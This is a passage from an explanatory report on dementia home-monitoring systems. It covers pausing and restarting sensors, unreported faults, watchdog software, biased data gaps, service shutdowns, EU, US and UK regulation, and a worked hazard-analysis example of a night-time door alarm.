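People may still overlook the light. *Somebody's Watching Me?* (Portnoff et al., 2015) tested whether people noticed the small light that shows a laptop's webcam is recording. Only 45% noticed it while working on the computer, and 5% while doing a task on paper in front of it. With a new on-screen indicator, the figures rose to 93% and 59%. A tiny light on a bookshelf would probably be no easier to notice than the webcam light, so the signal has to be large and somewhere people already look.

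People may not use the switch much, either. *Alexa, Are You Listening?* (Lau, Zimmerman and Schaub, 2018), a diary and interview study of 17 smart speaker users, found that they rarely used the privacy controls, which did not fit their needs. Pressing a mute button by hand defeats the purpose of a hands-free speaker. People don't need to speak to a monitoring system, so they might pause it more readily, but the study suggests that having a mute button doesn't prove a household is content.

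If anyone can reach the off switch, someone may press it by accident. *The SERENADE project* (Civitarese, Fiori and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants with mild cognitive impairment sometimes turned off the central computer or removed smart plugs by mistake. One person found the sleep sensor under the mattress, could not remember what it was, and unplugged it. A large "off" button next to a lamp would make such mistakes more likely.

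If each sensor has its own switch, a visitor or paid care worker can turn off the living-room microphone without disabling the front-door sensor. A relative who lives elsewhere should not be able to turn a microphone back on without the people in the room knowing, because they may have started a private conversation.

### Should the system switch itself back on?

The most reliable way to end forgotten pauses is to have the system resume by itself. In the invented week, ending every pause after three hours would cut the time off from 50.4 hours to 12. A reminder that works would cut it to 14.4 hours, so automatic resumption adds only 2.4 hours of monitoring a week compared with a good reminder. It adds much more if the caregiver tends to miss reminders.

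Whether an automatic restart is acceptable depends on why someone stopped the system. A caregiver who pauses monitoring for a visitor usually wants it to resume when the visitor leaves, so restarting on a timer is what they intended, as long as there is a warning first. But if someone stops the system because they object to it, an automatic restart after three hours overrides their refusal. If that person already suspects that the microphone listens in secret, the restart also confirms their fear.

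The software can't determine which of these cases led to a button press or a lost connection. It could prompt for a reason, but the reminder goes to the caregiver's phone, and the objection may have come from the person with dementia. A caregiver who taps "resume" may not know that her husband pressed the button because he was frightened.

Supporters of automatic resumption can reply that some refusals are brief, and that an hour's irritation should not leave a front door unmonitored all night in winter. This argument is stronger for a door sensor than for a microphone that detects anger. While the person with dementia can still take part in the decision, a family could agree that the door sensor turns itself back on and the microphone stays off until somebody in the room turns it on. The microphone would then miss more, but a missed breathing exercise is less serious than failing to notice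 that the person has left the house.

Restarting automatically after a crash doesn't override anyone's decision to turn the system off. The UVA system's automatic restarts are reasonable if the software records whether a component crashed or someone closed it. Without that record, the system could restart within minutes of someone deliberately pausing it.

### Faults that nobody reports

About a year into their trial, Gaugler and colleagues found that caregivers often did not report when the equipment stopped working. They began phoning each household with sensors every month, and families reported missing alerts and other problems more often as they used the system and talked to staff.

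A caregiver has to recognise a fault before reporting it. In homes where the person rarely does anything that triggers an alert, a broken system and a working one look the same. After 18 months, one woman in the trial wrote, "We have never gotten an alert," and suggested a refresher course to check that the family was using the system properly. Her relative may have done nothing to trigger an alert, the settings may have been unsuitable, or the sensors may have failed.

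An 88-year-old woman in the same trial had a heart attack and spent six days in hospital, and the system did not react. She had expected it to respond to such a change in the household, and lost confidence in it. She was unprotected whatever the cause, but her account doesn't establish that the equipment was broken. The family used to go to a lake for three or four days at a time, so the software may have learned that an empty house was normal, or nobody may have set an alert for long absences.

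Other caregivers gave up without telling anyone. One tried the system, found it too difficult, felt she should have been able to work it out, and stopped asking for help. Many others turned the sensors off or did not act on the alerts. A company that counts installed systems would include all these homes.

A caregiver interviewed by Anderson and colleagues said that someone in the household had accidentally knocked a sensor off the wall. They put it back, but "did not know if it was still working." The caregiver asked for an indicator on the device. That would be a cheap improvement if it showed that the sensor's readings were reaching the software, not just that the battery had power.

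### Software that watches the monitoring system

Developers can also use watchdog software, which checks that the monitoring system is working. In *M2G*, Ma, Alam and colleagues describe a watchdog that the UVA voice system later used. It checks whether the laptop is plugged in, whether its disk is nearly full, whether each program is running, and whether data files are still growing. If the charger is disconnected and the battery falls below 80%, the watchdog emails the researchers, who remind the household to plug in the laptop. Developers can also set it to restart a stopped program.

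Ma and colleagues tested watchdog software on a system for detecting agitation in people with dementia. In seven earlier home deployments, each a month long, staff had checked the system by hand twice a day, so a fault could go unnoticed for up to 12 hours. With the watchdog, data loss fell by about 90%. This comparison somewhat overstates the software's benefit, because the month with the watchdog took place in a semi-controlled setting, where there are fewer surprises and equipment is easier to reach.

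Their results from an earlier study of night-time incontinence have a similar weakness. That study, in 13 homes, lost 118 hours of bed-sensor data and 106 hours of smartwatch data. The team replayed the records and estimated that the watchdog would have cut the bed-sensor loss to 2.5 hours and the smartwatch loss to at most 4.5. This assumes that somebody fixes each problem as soon as the email arrives, but a researcher who gets an email at night can't put a watch back on a sleeping person's wrist.

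Sending every notice to the family would create a new burden. In a week-long test with a family of three, the watchdog found 42 errors, or six a day. Most came from low batteries in phones and watches, which the family could fix. But a caregiver who gets six technical messages a day will soon stop reading them, including the one about the front door. It would be better to send technicians the full list and notify the caregiver only when a function they rely on has stopped or they need to do something.

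A watchdog on the laptop can't report every failure either. It stops if the laptop loses power, and it can't send an email if the home's internet is down. A computer outside the home therefore has to check for a regular "still working" signal and raise the alarm when it does not arrive. SERENADE's technicians get an alert when they can't reach a home's central computer from outside, and a daily report of missing data.

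### How long should silence last?

Some sensors send readings at fixed intervals, so a missing reading is noticeable within minutes. Others, such as many door and motion sensors, send a signal only when something happens, so a silent door sensor may mean that nobody has gone out or that the sensor has failed. Ma and colleagues could not tell "no event" from "error" for such sensors, so their software displayed only the time of the last update.

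In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Successful Residential Sensing Deployments* (2011), Hnat, Srinivasan and colleagues, who had installed over 1,200 sensors in more than 20 homes, counted a motion sensor as down only after it had sent nothing for 36 hours. That was acceptable for research on household activity, but a caregiver who relies on a motion sensor at night could go a whole night without it. A shorter limit would produce false fault notices whenever the family went away for a day.

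Regular "still working" signals solve most of this problem. If a door sensor sends one every hour and the software reports a fault after three misses, the caregiver learns about a dead sensor within about four hours. The extra signals use battery power, so the batteries need changing more often. Plugging sensors into the wall does not necessarily help. Hnat and colleagues found that wall-powered devices were 2.3 times as likely to lose power as battery-powered ones, partly because people unplug them to use the socket for something else.

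They also worked out why sensors had failed by looking at which ones went silent together. If one plug-in sensor stops, somebody has probably unplugged it. If everything on mains power stops, there has been a power cut, and if only the devices that use broadband stop, the internet is down. This lets the developer send a useful message, such as "check the plug behind the sofa." The method works less well for a system with one microphone and one laptop, because nearly every failure looks the same remotely.

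A sensor can also send signals on time and still be wrong. *The Hitchiker's Guide to Successful Living Lab Operations* (2022) gives the example of a light sensor that reads zero when the lamp is on and 1,000 when it is off. Both values are in the normal range, so an automatic range check would pass them. M2G also looks for readings that never change, but it would miss this fault because the readings do change. The only sure test is to do something, such as opening the front door, and see whether it appears in the app.

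Even with good software, some repairs need a person on site. *Towards Large-Scale Autonomous Wireless Sensor Networks* (2019) describes Piloteur, a system that managed more than 180 devices in 45 homes. It repaired most faults by itself and remotely handled thousands of software failures that could have put devices out of service. Keeping just over 75% of the devices running still took 26 visits. A family without a technician on call can expect more broken devices or more work.

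One SERENADE participant withdrew because their caregiver saw no clear benefit and found the frequent technician visits a burden. Automated calls like those Serban is testing in the Minder homes might avoid some visits by asking a household to check a plug, but a person with dementia who lives alone may not be able to follow the instructions.

### "Not monitoring" is different from "no problem"

Many of these failures become dangerous only when the caregiver's app doesn't show them. If the app shows a green tick until it receives a report of a problem, the tick will stay on after the sensors stop working. The app should show the tick only while it has recent confirmation that the system is working, then change to a message such as "not monitoring since 14:10". The phone has to make this change itself, because a system that has lost its connection can't send the update.

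The message should also state which function the family has lost, because "Sensor 4 offline" means little to a tired caregiver. A message such as "The front door alarm will not wake you tonight" lets them know to lock the door, sleep nearer to it or ask someone to stay.

Showing every outage can worry caregivers. Home internet connections often drop for a few minutes, and if the display turned red each time, people would learn to ignore it. A short delay before the warning reduces this problem, but the right length depends on what the system is monitoring. Losing a microphone for ten minutes hardly matters, but someone could leave the house and walk down the road in that time, so a door sensor needs a shorter delay.

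The display can also reveal private choices. If a daughter in another city sees "paused by Dad, 15:00 to 17:00", she may ring to ask why, and he may stop pausing the system. Distant relatives need to know when it is off so that they don't rely on it, but they don't need to know who paused it or why.

### Gaps that distort the record

Missing hours also affect what the software and the family learn from the record. The simplest mistake is to count them as zero. In the earlier example, the home usually produces 40 movement readings a night. Suppose the person becomes restless enough to produce 70 every night, but the motion sensor is unplugged for three nights that week. If the software counts those nights as zero, the weekly average is (4 × 70) ÷ 7 = 40, so the score is zero and the restless week looks normal.

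Software should therefore leave missing nights out of the average and show how many nights it covers. Such errors are common even in shared research data. Gaboury and Hallé checked several public smart-home datasets and found that most broke basic assumptions about how sensors behave, for instance by recording events in an impossible order.

Leaving out the hours when the system was off gives a fair picture only if they resemble the recorded hours, and they may not. A caregiver who feels an argument coming may switch off the microphone out of shame or fear of who might listen. The person with dementia may unplug the system when already upset and suspicious. In both cases, the system misses the moments it was built to detect.

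If a couple has ten arguments a week and the microphone is off during four of them, the system records six. If it was off for 12 hours that week, a developer who corrects for the lost time would estimate 6 × 168 ÷ 156 ≈ 6.5 arguments, still far below ten. Suppose that three months later the couple has sixteen arguments a week, and the microphone is off during ten. The system again records six, so the household seems stable even though things are getting much worse.

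If people mainly pause the system for pleasant visits, the record will instead make the home look more tense than it is. The UVA papers don't report when households paused, so the direction and size of any bias in their data are unknown.

Switching the system off also affects its advice. The UVA recommender had to be running, and the caregiver had to reply, for it to learn which tips worked. If a caregiver switches it off during the worst arguments, the software will favour tips that suit milder ones.

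Developers can look for this bias by comparing the ten minutes before each pause with other periods from the same home. If voices are louder before pauses, the pauses are probably not random. The check will miss people who pause before an argument starts. Developers could also ask for a reason for each pause, such as "visitor" or "private talk", but that would make pausing harder and create another record of the household's private life. In a small study, it may be better to accept the uncertainty and ask families about their pauses at the end.

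### Storms, phone lines and companies that close

The UVA deployments also had power and internet problems. One caregiver told Ko and colleagues that a storm had left "some windows of time where we weren't connected," and other homes had low batteries or unstable internet. The researchers say the team resolved these problems quickly, and a few hours without stress-management tips did little harm.

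In a power cut, a laptop can run on its battery for a while, but a home router usually can't, so the software may detect an event and be unable to alert anyone. A small backup battery for the router helps if the cut is short. A bell that rings inside the house doesn't need the internet, but it helps only if someone is there to hear it.

The connection outside the home can also fail, as happened during the UK's move from analogue to digital landlines. Many telecare alarms use the phone line to reach a monitoring centre. Ofcom (2025), the UK communications regulator, fined Virgin Media £23.8 million for its treatment of telecare customers during the switch. Between August 2022 and December 2023, the company failed to identify many of these customers properly, and it disconnected some who had not responded to its messages about the change, so their alarms could not reach the monitoring centres.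 Ofcom found that this put thousands of vulnerable people at direct risk of harm.

Disconnecting customers who don't respond is especially dangerous for people with dementia, who may not understand or remember a letter about their phone line. Virgin Media has since checked its records by hand and contacted 42,991 telecare customers. It now keeps trying to reach people who don't respond instead of disconnecting them. After any change of phone or broadband supplier, a caregiver can check the connection in a minute by pressing the alarm button and waiting for someone to answer.

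Digital lines also depend on power in the home, because they need a working router. The old copper lines carried power from the telephone exchange, so a basic phone kept working in a power cut. On a digital line, even a telecare unit with its own battery can't call for help through a router that is off.

Companies also close services on purpose. In June 2024 Amazon ended Alexa Together, a subscription that let people monitor an older relative remotely and gave the relative access to an urgent-response line. In April 2022 the smart-home company Insteon shut down its servers without warning, and customers' apps stopped working. A group of customers later bought the business and restored the service, but customers could not have counted on that.

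Advance notice of a shutdown helps only if it reaches the person who depends on the system. The account may belong to a son who set it up years ago and no longer reads the emails, while his father's wife relies on the alerts every night. A sensor whose basic function works without the company's servers, such as a door contact that sounds a bell in the bedroom, gives the family more time to find a replacement.

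### Taking the system out

Most families will eventually stop needing or wanting the system. Staff removed equipment early from eight of the 88 homes in the Gaugler trial because the caregiver asked or the person with dementia no longer agreed. Other families no longer needed parts of it. One woman who had retired and was with her husband nearly all the time no longer wanted the refrigerator sensor, but said of the front door sensor, "I'd like to keep that one."

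If the person with dementia objects, the family should turn the sensor off first and then work out what to do instead, because a long handover would amount to ignoring the objection. If the family has outgrown the system, they can take more time. The caregiver can go through the alerts one by one and identify what each replaced. If the bed sensor let her sleep instead of getting up to check, she needs another arrangement for the first night without it, such as a pressure mat with a simple buzzer.

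Everyone who receives alerts needs to know the shutdown date, including the neighbour with the key, who might otherwise assume that no alerts means the person is safe. The family should also take the disused sensors off the walls. Visitors can't tell that they no longer work, and a new care worker may assume that the bedroom door still has an alarm.

Research projects have a fixed end date, which can come at a bad time for the family. The UVA team could afford equipment for only four homes at once, so it collected each set after four months to prepare it for the next household. Some caregivers had hoped the study would continue. They could still do the breathing exercises without the equipment, and some planned to. But a caregiver who has learned to sleep knowing a door sensor will wake her loses that alarm when the equipment goes, so the researchers should arrange a replacement before they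 collect it.

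## What do law and official standards require?

The rules for a home monitoring system depend mainly on what its maker says it is for. The same microphone and software can count as a wellness product, a medical device or a banned workplace tool. As of December 2026, companies can still sell many of these systems to families in the European Union, the United States or the United Kingdom without any outside body checking that they work.

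Suppose a company has an anger detector like the one in the UVA voice system and is deciding how to describe it.

| Stated purpose | Likely result |
|---|---|
| "Helps family caregivers notice stress and take a break" | A wellness product in the US, a "high-risk" AI system in the EU, probably not a medical device in the UK |
| "Detects agitation in Alzheimer's disease so that doctors can adjust medication" | A medical device in all three |
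| "Shows home care agencies which workers lose their temper" | Illegal in the EU, subject to privacy and employment law in the US and UK |

Regulators in the EU and US consider a product's advertising and instructions as well as its packaging when deciding whether it is a medical device. A company that calls its product a wellness aid but publishes a relative's story about how it detected an infection weakens its claim that the product is not a medical device.

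### Emotion recognition under the EU's AI Act

The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, regulates AI systems according to their risk. It defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers people's emotions or intentions from biometric data, meaning measurements of their bodies or behaviour, including their voices. Outside workplaces and schools, the Act allows these systems but classes them as high-risk and imposes detailed duties on the companies that make them.

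The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) give the example of a smartwatch, similar to the UVA system, that uses voice and heart rate to help wearers recognise their moods and then suggests ways to feel better. The Commission considers it high-risk even if only the wearer sees the results. A company cannot avoid the rules by saying that its system detects an "angry attitude" instead of anger. It could claim an exemption for a system that poses no significant risk, but not if the system profiles people. Keeping a running record of someone's anger probably counts as profiling.

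Software that only reports a raised voice is not emotion recognition unless someone uses it to infer an emotion. A company could therefore sell an alert for loud voices in the kitchen and leave the caregiver to interpret it.

Text raises a similar problem because, according to the *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, software that infers emotion from written text does not use biometric data. A developer could argue that this also covers software that transcribes a couple's quarrel and asks a language model whether they were angry. If that argument succeeded, a system that processes every word would face lighter rules than one that measures only pitch and loudness.

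Some products that don't detect emotion may also be high-risk. The European Commission gives the example of software that infers the stage of a patient's illness from the way they walk. The same reasoning could apply to home radar or depth sensors that classify people's health by their gait, and to software that looks for cognitive decline in speech.

### Paid care workers and the workplace ban

Since February 2025 the AI Act has banned AI that infers people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission interprets "workplace" to include temporary and mobile sites, whatever the worker's contract. On that reading, a private home is a workplace while a paid care worker is on shift.

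An agency therefore can't install a detector to find out which workers sound irritable. It also can't justify one as protection against burnout, because the Commission limits the medical exception to certified medical devices and excludes general monitoring of stress. In the Commission's call-centre example, workers may use emotion recognition for personal training if managers never see the results and the results don't affect the workers' jobs. An agency might be able to offer its workers a private stress prompt on the same terms.

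A system meant for the family caregiver is different, even if it sometimes picks up a worker's voice. The Commission accepts that some systems aimed at other people, including in medical care, will unavoidably capture staff, and it places them outside the ban. Whoever runs them must still try to avoid screening workers and make sure that workers suffer no harm as a result. The UVA system's filter for unregistered voices is an imperfect safeguard of this kind.

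The hardest case is a family that registers a live-in worker's voice to learn whether she gets angry with their mother. The ban covers companies that sell a system for this purpose. It is less clear whether the ban covers the family, because the Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal reasons, and employing someone may not be purely personal. The family could argue that the ban's safety exception applies because detecting abuse protects their mother's health. But the Commission interprets that exception narrowly and asks whether a less intrusive method, such as unannounced visits, would work.

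Since August 2026, the AI Act has required organisations that use emotion recognition to tell the people exposed to it. The Act exempts personal use, so a caregiver who buys a system privately has no duty under it to tell visitors. Recording law may still require visitors' consent.

### High-risk duties and their new dates

Once the high-risk duties apply, companies will have to manage risks throughout a product's life, use suitable training data, keep technical records and provide for human oversight. Their instructions will have to state how accurate the system is and, where appropriate, how well it works for particular groups. A company selling an anger detector might have to disclose how well the detector works on the voices of people with dementia.

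These duties were due to start for emotion recognition in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The existing bans still apply, according to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026).

One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first relevant standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and are still working on the others.

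Until the official standards are finished, a company must have its emotion detector assessed by a notified body, an independent organisation that a government has approved to assess products. Once they are finished, a company that fully applies them may assess its own product, so there could be fewer outside checks.

Under the amended law, the high-risk duties apply to a model already on the market when they take effect only if its design later changes significantly. If a company lawfully sells its first anger detector on 1 December 2027, it can still sell the same model in 2032 without meeting those duties. Retraining the detector on older people's voices might count as a significant change, so the rule could discourage a company from improving it. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

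Developers can test a high-risk system in real homes before selling it. They need informed consent, protection for vulnerable participants and a test plan approved by the national authority. The test can normally last up to six months, so a four-month trial like those in the UVA homes would fit.

### When a monitor is a medical device in the EU

EU medical-device law covers software that its manufacturer intends for purposes such as diagnosing, monitoring or predicting disease. It excludes software for lifestyle and well-being. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is usually in class IIa or higher, and a notified body must assess it before sale. Most other medical software is in class I, where manufacturers declare their own products compliant.

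A product's device class also affects its status under the AI Act. A medical device that uses AI is high-risk under the Act's product rules only if device law requires an outside assessment. Software probably needs one if the company says its bathroom sensors detect urinary infections, but the same software may need neither an outside assessment nor the AI Act's high-risk procedures if the company says only that the sensors report "changes in routine".

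A fall alert may be outside both sets of rules if its maker sells it only as a way to call for help. Its safety purpose makes it high-risk only if it is part of a regulated product that needs an outside assessment for health or safety reasons. The European Union's 2026 amendments confirm that an assessment required only because of a product's radio signals does not count. The high-risk list includes AI systems that ambulance services use to decide whom to reach first, but not alerts that call a family member.

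### Impact assessments

Data-protection law already applies to these systems, even if the AI Act's dates change. In the EU and the UK, an organisation must carry out a data-protection impact assessment before it uses personal data in a way that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. European data-protection authorities list nine criteria for high risk and advise that meeting two is usually enough to require an assessment. A dementia monitoring system typically meets at least four: systematic monitoring, health information, vulnerable people and new technology.

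The assessment has to describe what happens to the data, explain why this is necessary and proportionate, identify the risks and say how the organisation will reduce them. Where appropriate, the organisation must also ask the people affected for their views. If a high risk remains, it must consult the data-protection authority before starting. A proper assessment of a system like UVA's would cover the handling of stored sound, which the team's papers only partly explain.

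A family doesn't have to do an assessment, because the law exempts purely household activities. The company that supplies the system isn't exempt. But it has no general duty to publish its assessment, so a family has to ask for a summary and may not get one.

From December 2027, public bodies and private organisations that provide public services will also have to assess the effect on fundamental rights before using an emotion recognition system. The 2026 amendments let them reuse relevant parts of their data-protection assessment. A system that the AI Act does not ban may still break data-protection law, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

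The AI Act's definition of biometric data covers voice measurements whether or not they can identify the speaker, while the definition in data-protection law covers only those that allow or confirm identification. A detector that measures only tone could therefore count as biometric under the AI Act but not under data-protection law. Speaker identification would probably count under both.

### The American line between wellness and medicine

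The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices. *General Wellness* (2026), FDA guidance revised in January, explains which products the agency does not actively regulate. These products must have only a general wellness purpose and pose little risk to safety. Managing stress or sleep counts as a general wellness purpose, but diagnosing, treating or monitoring a disease does not.

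Federal law excludes wellness software from the definition of a medical device. For physical wellness products that might still be devices, the FDA chooses not to enforce the rules. The law firm Cooley's *FDA Opens Aperture for Wearables in Latest General Wellness Guidance* (2026) describes the FDA's revised guidance as more flexible because it expressly includes wearables that estimate measurements such as blood pressure.

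Some details matter for home monitoring:

- Software can alert relatives and remain a wellness product. One of the FDA's examples tells a family member about someone's unhealthy eating.
- A product can say that it "may help living well with" a chronic condition if experts generally accept that healthy habits help. One example coaches breathing and relaxation for people with migraines.
- A wellness product that takes body measurements can suggest seeing a health professional, but it can't name a disease, call the reading abnormal or provide continuing alerts to manage an illness.

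A sleep mat could therefore notify a caregiver that her husband's sleep has changed and that a professional's opinion may help, but a "possible infection" alert would probably make it a medical device.

An anger detector that suggests breathing exercises to family caregivers fits the wellness category well, as long as its maker describes it as helping with the caregiver's stress and not as treating dementia. The boundary is not always obvious. Covington's *FDA issues revised guidance on general wellness products* (2026), another law firm's analysis, warns that the revision adds ambiguities that may be hard to handle in practice.

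Fall alerts don't fit neatly into any of the wellness categories, but they can still avoid review before sale. FDA rules put bed-exit alarms for patients in the lowest device class and exempt them from that review. Under a separate policy, the agency doesn't intend to enforce device rules for software that lets a patient or caregiver send a general emergency notification.

The FDA states that being in the wellness category does not show that a product is safe or effective. The label "FDA registered" does not show this either, because registration is an administrative step and not an approval.

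The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices and expects companies to have scientific evidence for health claims, but it usually acts after people have bought the product. The Consumer Product Safety Commission handles hazards, such as an overheating charger, in products that are not medical devices. HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, generally doesn't apply to a company that sells directly to families.

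Some state laws add protections. Illinois requires companies to get written permission before collecting a voiceprint, a rule that could cover speaker identification. Virginia and Colorado require larger companies to assess the risks of using sensitive data, but a small monitoring company may fall below the threshold.

### British device rules, NHS standards and care regulators

In the UK, too, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose. Manufacturers must register devices with the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) before selling them in Great Britain. British rules come from older EU directives, which put much stand-alone software in the lowest class, for which companies declare their own compliance. The MHRA has proposed stricter classes for some software, so a family should check a product's current class in the public register.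 Northern Ireland follows EU device law.

The NHS has two further standards for health software, whether or not it is a medical device. According to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, DCB0129 requires manufacturers to manage clinical risks, keep safety documents and appoint a clinical safety officer. DCB0160 requires the organisation that adopts the software to assess the risks of using it. This second assessment matters because a safe product can be dangerous in a service where nobody reads its alerts at weekends.

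According to NHS Digital's *Clinical risk management standards*, both standards are mandatory under the Health and Social Care Act 2012. However, NHS England's guidance for developers, *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards*, presents them as conditions for NHS adoption of a technology. They clearly cover a service such as MinderCare, but it is less clear whether they cover a sensor kit that a daughter buys online. A consultation on revising both standards closed in September 2026.

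The Care Quality Commission, which regulates care providers in England, has issued guidance on surveillance for providers and separate advice for families. The regulator neither requires nor forbids cameras and recording equipment. Providers should have a clear purpose, consider less intrusive options and consult the people affected. An inspector can ask a home care agency how it made these decisions, but the regulator doesn't inspect families who install their own equipment.

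The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act's emotion recognition category. Its data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, warned organisations in 2022 that emotion analysis was immature and could discriminate. That warning doesn't ban anger detectors, but a company would have to address it in its impact assessment.

### Three products under three sets of rules

Each likely result applies if the company sells the product directly to a family and makes no medical claims, except in the third row.

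| Product | European Union | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall alert that calls for help | General product-safety law; usually not high-risk AI | Often no FDA review before sale | General product-safety law; NHS standards apply if the NHS adopts it |
| Routine-change alert | Usually neither a medical device nor high-risk AI | Wellness product if it only tracks sleep and activity | Usually not a medical device |
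| Routine-change alert sold to detect infections | Medical device, probably with an outside assessment; AI Act duties from August 2028 | Medical device | Medical device, registered with the MHRA |
| Anger detector for a family caregiver | High-risk AI; duties from December 2027 for new or significantly changed models | Wellness product | No special category; data-protection law applies |

### How a product reaches a home unchecked

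In a hypothetical example, a company launches a kit in early 2027 with a door alarm, a sleep mat and an anger detector. It sells the kit online, promises "peace of mind" and "less stress", and never mentions a disease.

In the United States, the FDA doesn't review the monitoring kit. In the United Kingdom, the kit isn't a medical device, and no NHS organisation is involved that would ask for a safety file. In the European Union, the kit's anger detector is high-risk, but the duties for high-risk systems haven't started, and the company can keep selling the same model after they do. The company writes its own impact assessment in both the EU and the UK. Nobody outside the company has tested whether the door alarm wakes anyone.

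The kit may still carry a CE mark, the manufacturer's declaration that a product meets the EU rules that apply to it. For an ordinary sensor, those rules may cover only matters such as electrical safety and radio signals. A family should ask which rules the mark refers to, because they may not cover false alarms or missed falls.

### Should the rules be lighter or stricter?

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the AI Act overregulates and requires too much of high-risk systems, and that the 2026 amendments mostly bought time. Home monitoring offers some support for this view. The UVA team could afford equipment for only four homes at once, and a small developer might struggle to pay for an outside assessment of software that suggests breathing exercises. A mistaken suggestion usually wastes only a few minutes of the caregiver's time.

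Strict rules on medical claims can also leave families with less information. A company may know that its sensors detect about two-thirds of urinary infections. If saying so would cause the product to be regulated as a medical device, the company has a reason to advertise that it detects "changes in routine" instead, and caregivers may not learn how many infections it misses.

Supporters of stricter rules can reply that families have no practical way to test a detector, since no ordinary customer will hire people to label recordings as the UVA team did. Enforcement after sale depends on complaints, but a caregiver may never know about an event the system missed, and a person with dementia may be unable to complain. EU lawmakers added the ban on emotion recognition at work, which was not in the Commission's original proposal. Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies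 in the Workplace* welcomes the addition.

The disagreement depends partly on how much families lose when a product arrives late. If monitoring clearly reduced caregivers' stress, families would lose a lot from a year's delay. The larger trials found no such effect, which weakens the case for rushing products to market. But they don't show that an outside assessment would have made the products more useful.

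The present rules also match physical danger poorly. In the EU, an anger detector faces more scrutiny than a basic fall alert, although a missed fall can leave someone on the floor all night. The AI Act is stricter on anger detectors because it protects privacy and dignity as well as physical safety, and a microphone that judges people's moods threatens privacy and dignity. Those strict rules are justified, but alarms that caregivers rely on while they sleep need stronger rules too. A modest rule would require vendors of those alarms to publish missed events and false alarms per day from real homes, and to tell customers promptly when monitoring stops. This would cost far less than a full medical assessment.

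## What should be checked, and in what order, before the system goes live?

A monitoring system can reach a family without any outside test, so most of the checking falls to its maker, the service that supplies it and the family. Two methods from safety engineering can help. A hazard analysis lists the ways the system could lead to harm and what the maker will do about each one. An assurance case, often called a safety case, is a written argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use, with evidence for each claim.

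### Two established methods

ISO 14971, *Medical devices — Application of risk management to medical devices* (2019), is the main international standard for risk in medical devices. It is published by the International Organization for Standardization and defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, and risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. If a door alarm fails to ring and a man with dementia goes outdoors in winter while his wife sleeps, the missing alarm is the hazard, his being outdoors while she sleeps is the hazardous situation, and the harm may be hypothermia.

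Makers of other products, including a company that sells only "peace of mind", can use the same process. ISO requires manufacturers to set criteria for acceptable risk but doesn't specify the levels. The company has to decide how many missed exits are too many and be able to justify that limit.

The University of York developed a method for machine learning called AMLAS, which Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, set out in six stages. Developers

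1. define what the learned component must do to keep people safe
2. turn that into requirements they can measure
3. collect suitable data
4. train the model and record their choices
5. test it on data they did not use in development
6. install it in the real system, test it again and keep monitoring it.

AMLAS covers only the learned component, so Hawkins and colleagues advise using it alongside standards for the whole system. In a home, the whole system includes the bell, the broadband connection and the caregiver who has to get out of bed to respond.

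ISO (2026) published guidance in June on applying its risk standard to machine learning, but the guidance excludes devices that use large language models. In the final draft, ISO (2026) advises developers to set a product's acceptance criteria at the start so that test results don't influence them. For example, a team that records a false alarm every 12 nights can easily convince itself that one every 10 nights was always the right limit.

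### A worked example: an alarm for a sleeping caregiver

In this invented example, Ruth looks after her husband Martin, who has dementia and has twice gone out at night. Their adult son lives with them and often comes home late from work. A plain bell on the front door would wake Ruth whenever he came in, so a company offers them a system with a learned detector. If only Ruth and Martin lived there, the plain bell would probably be better and would need much less testing.

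The system has contact sensors on the outside doors, a motion sensor in the hall and a mat under Martin's side of the mattress. If a door opens between 10 p.m. and 7 a.m. and the detector classifies the event as Martin going out, a unit beside Ruth's bed rings. If she doesn't press its button within a minute, the system phones a neighbour who has a key.

The company first works out how quickly the bell must ring. Martin walks at 0.8 metres a second, and the nearest busy road is 120 metres away, so he could reach it in 150 seconds. Ruth walks twice as fast. If she leaves the house 75 seconds after him, she will catch up with him just as he reaches the road. She needs 60 seconds to wake and get to the door, so the bell must ring within 15 seconds of Martin leaving.

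AMLAS developers derive requirements in a similar way. In *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) use a self-driving car's speed and its braking distance on a bad road to work out how far away it must recognise a stop sign.

The calculation also shows where the alarm won't work. If the road were only 60 metres away, Ruth would have to leave within 38 seconds, which she can't do even if the bell rings at once. Ringing when Martin gets out of bed would give her more time, but would also wake her whenever he went to the toilet. The company therefore writes these limits into its statement of intended use:

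- The alarm is for a person with dementia whose caregiver sleeps in the same home and can walk faster than they can.
- It covers only doors that have a sensor, and only at night.
- It cannot find someone who has already left.
- It is unsuitable where the person could reach a busy road or open water before the caregiver could catch up.

ISO also asks manufacturers to consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning unintended uses that follow from predictable human behaviour. A daughter might buy the alarm for a father who lives alone, or Ruth might leave it running while she spends a night away. The instructions should mention both cases, and setup should not finish until someone enters the name of a person who will respond.

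Next, the company sets its acceptance criteria. Hawkins and colleagues suggest basing them on existing systems, published standards and the views of people who know the setting. Here the company compares the alarm with a plain door bell and asks caregivers how many needless wakings they would accept. It decides that the alarm must

- catch at least 95% of exits
- ring within 15 seconds
- give no more than one false alarm in 30 nights
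- show any fault within an hour.

As an illustration, if Martin went out five times a year, a detector that catches 95% of exits would miss about one every four years. Ruth may accept that risk, but only if the company tells her about it.

### What could go wrong

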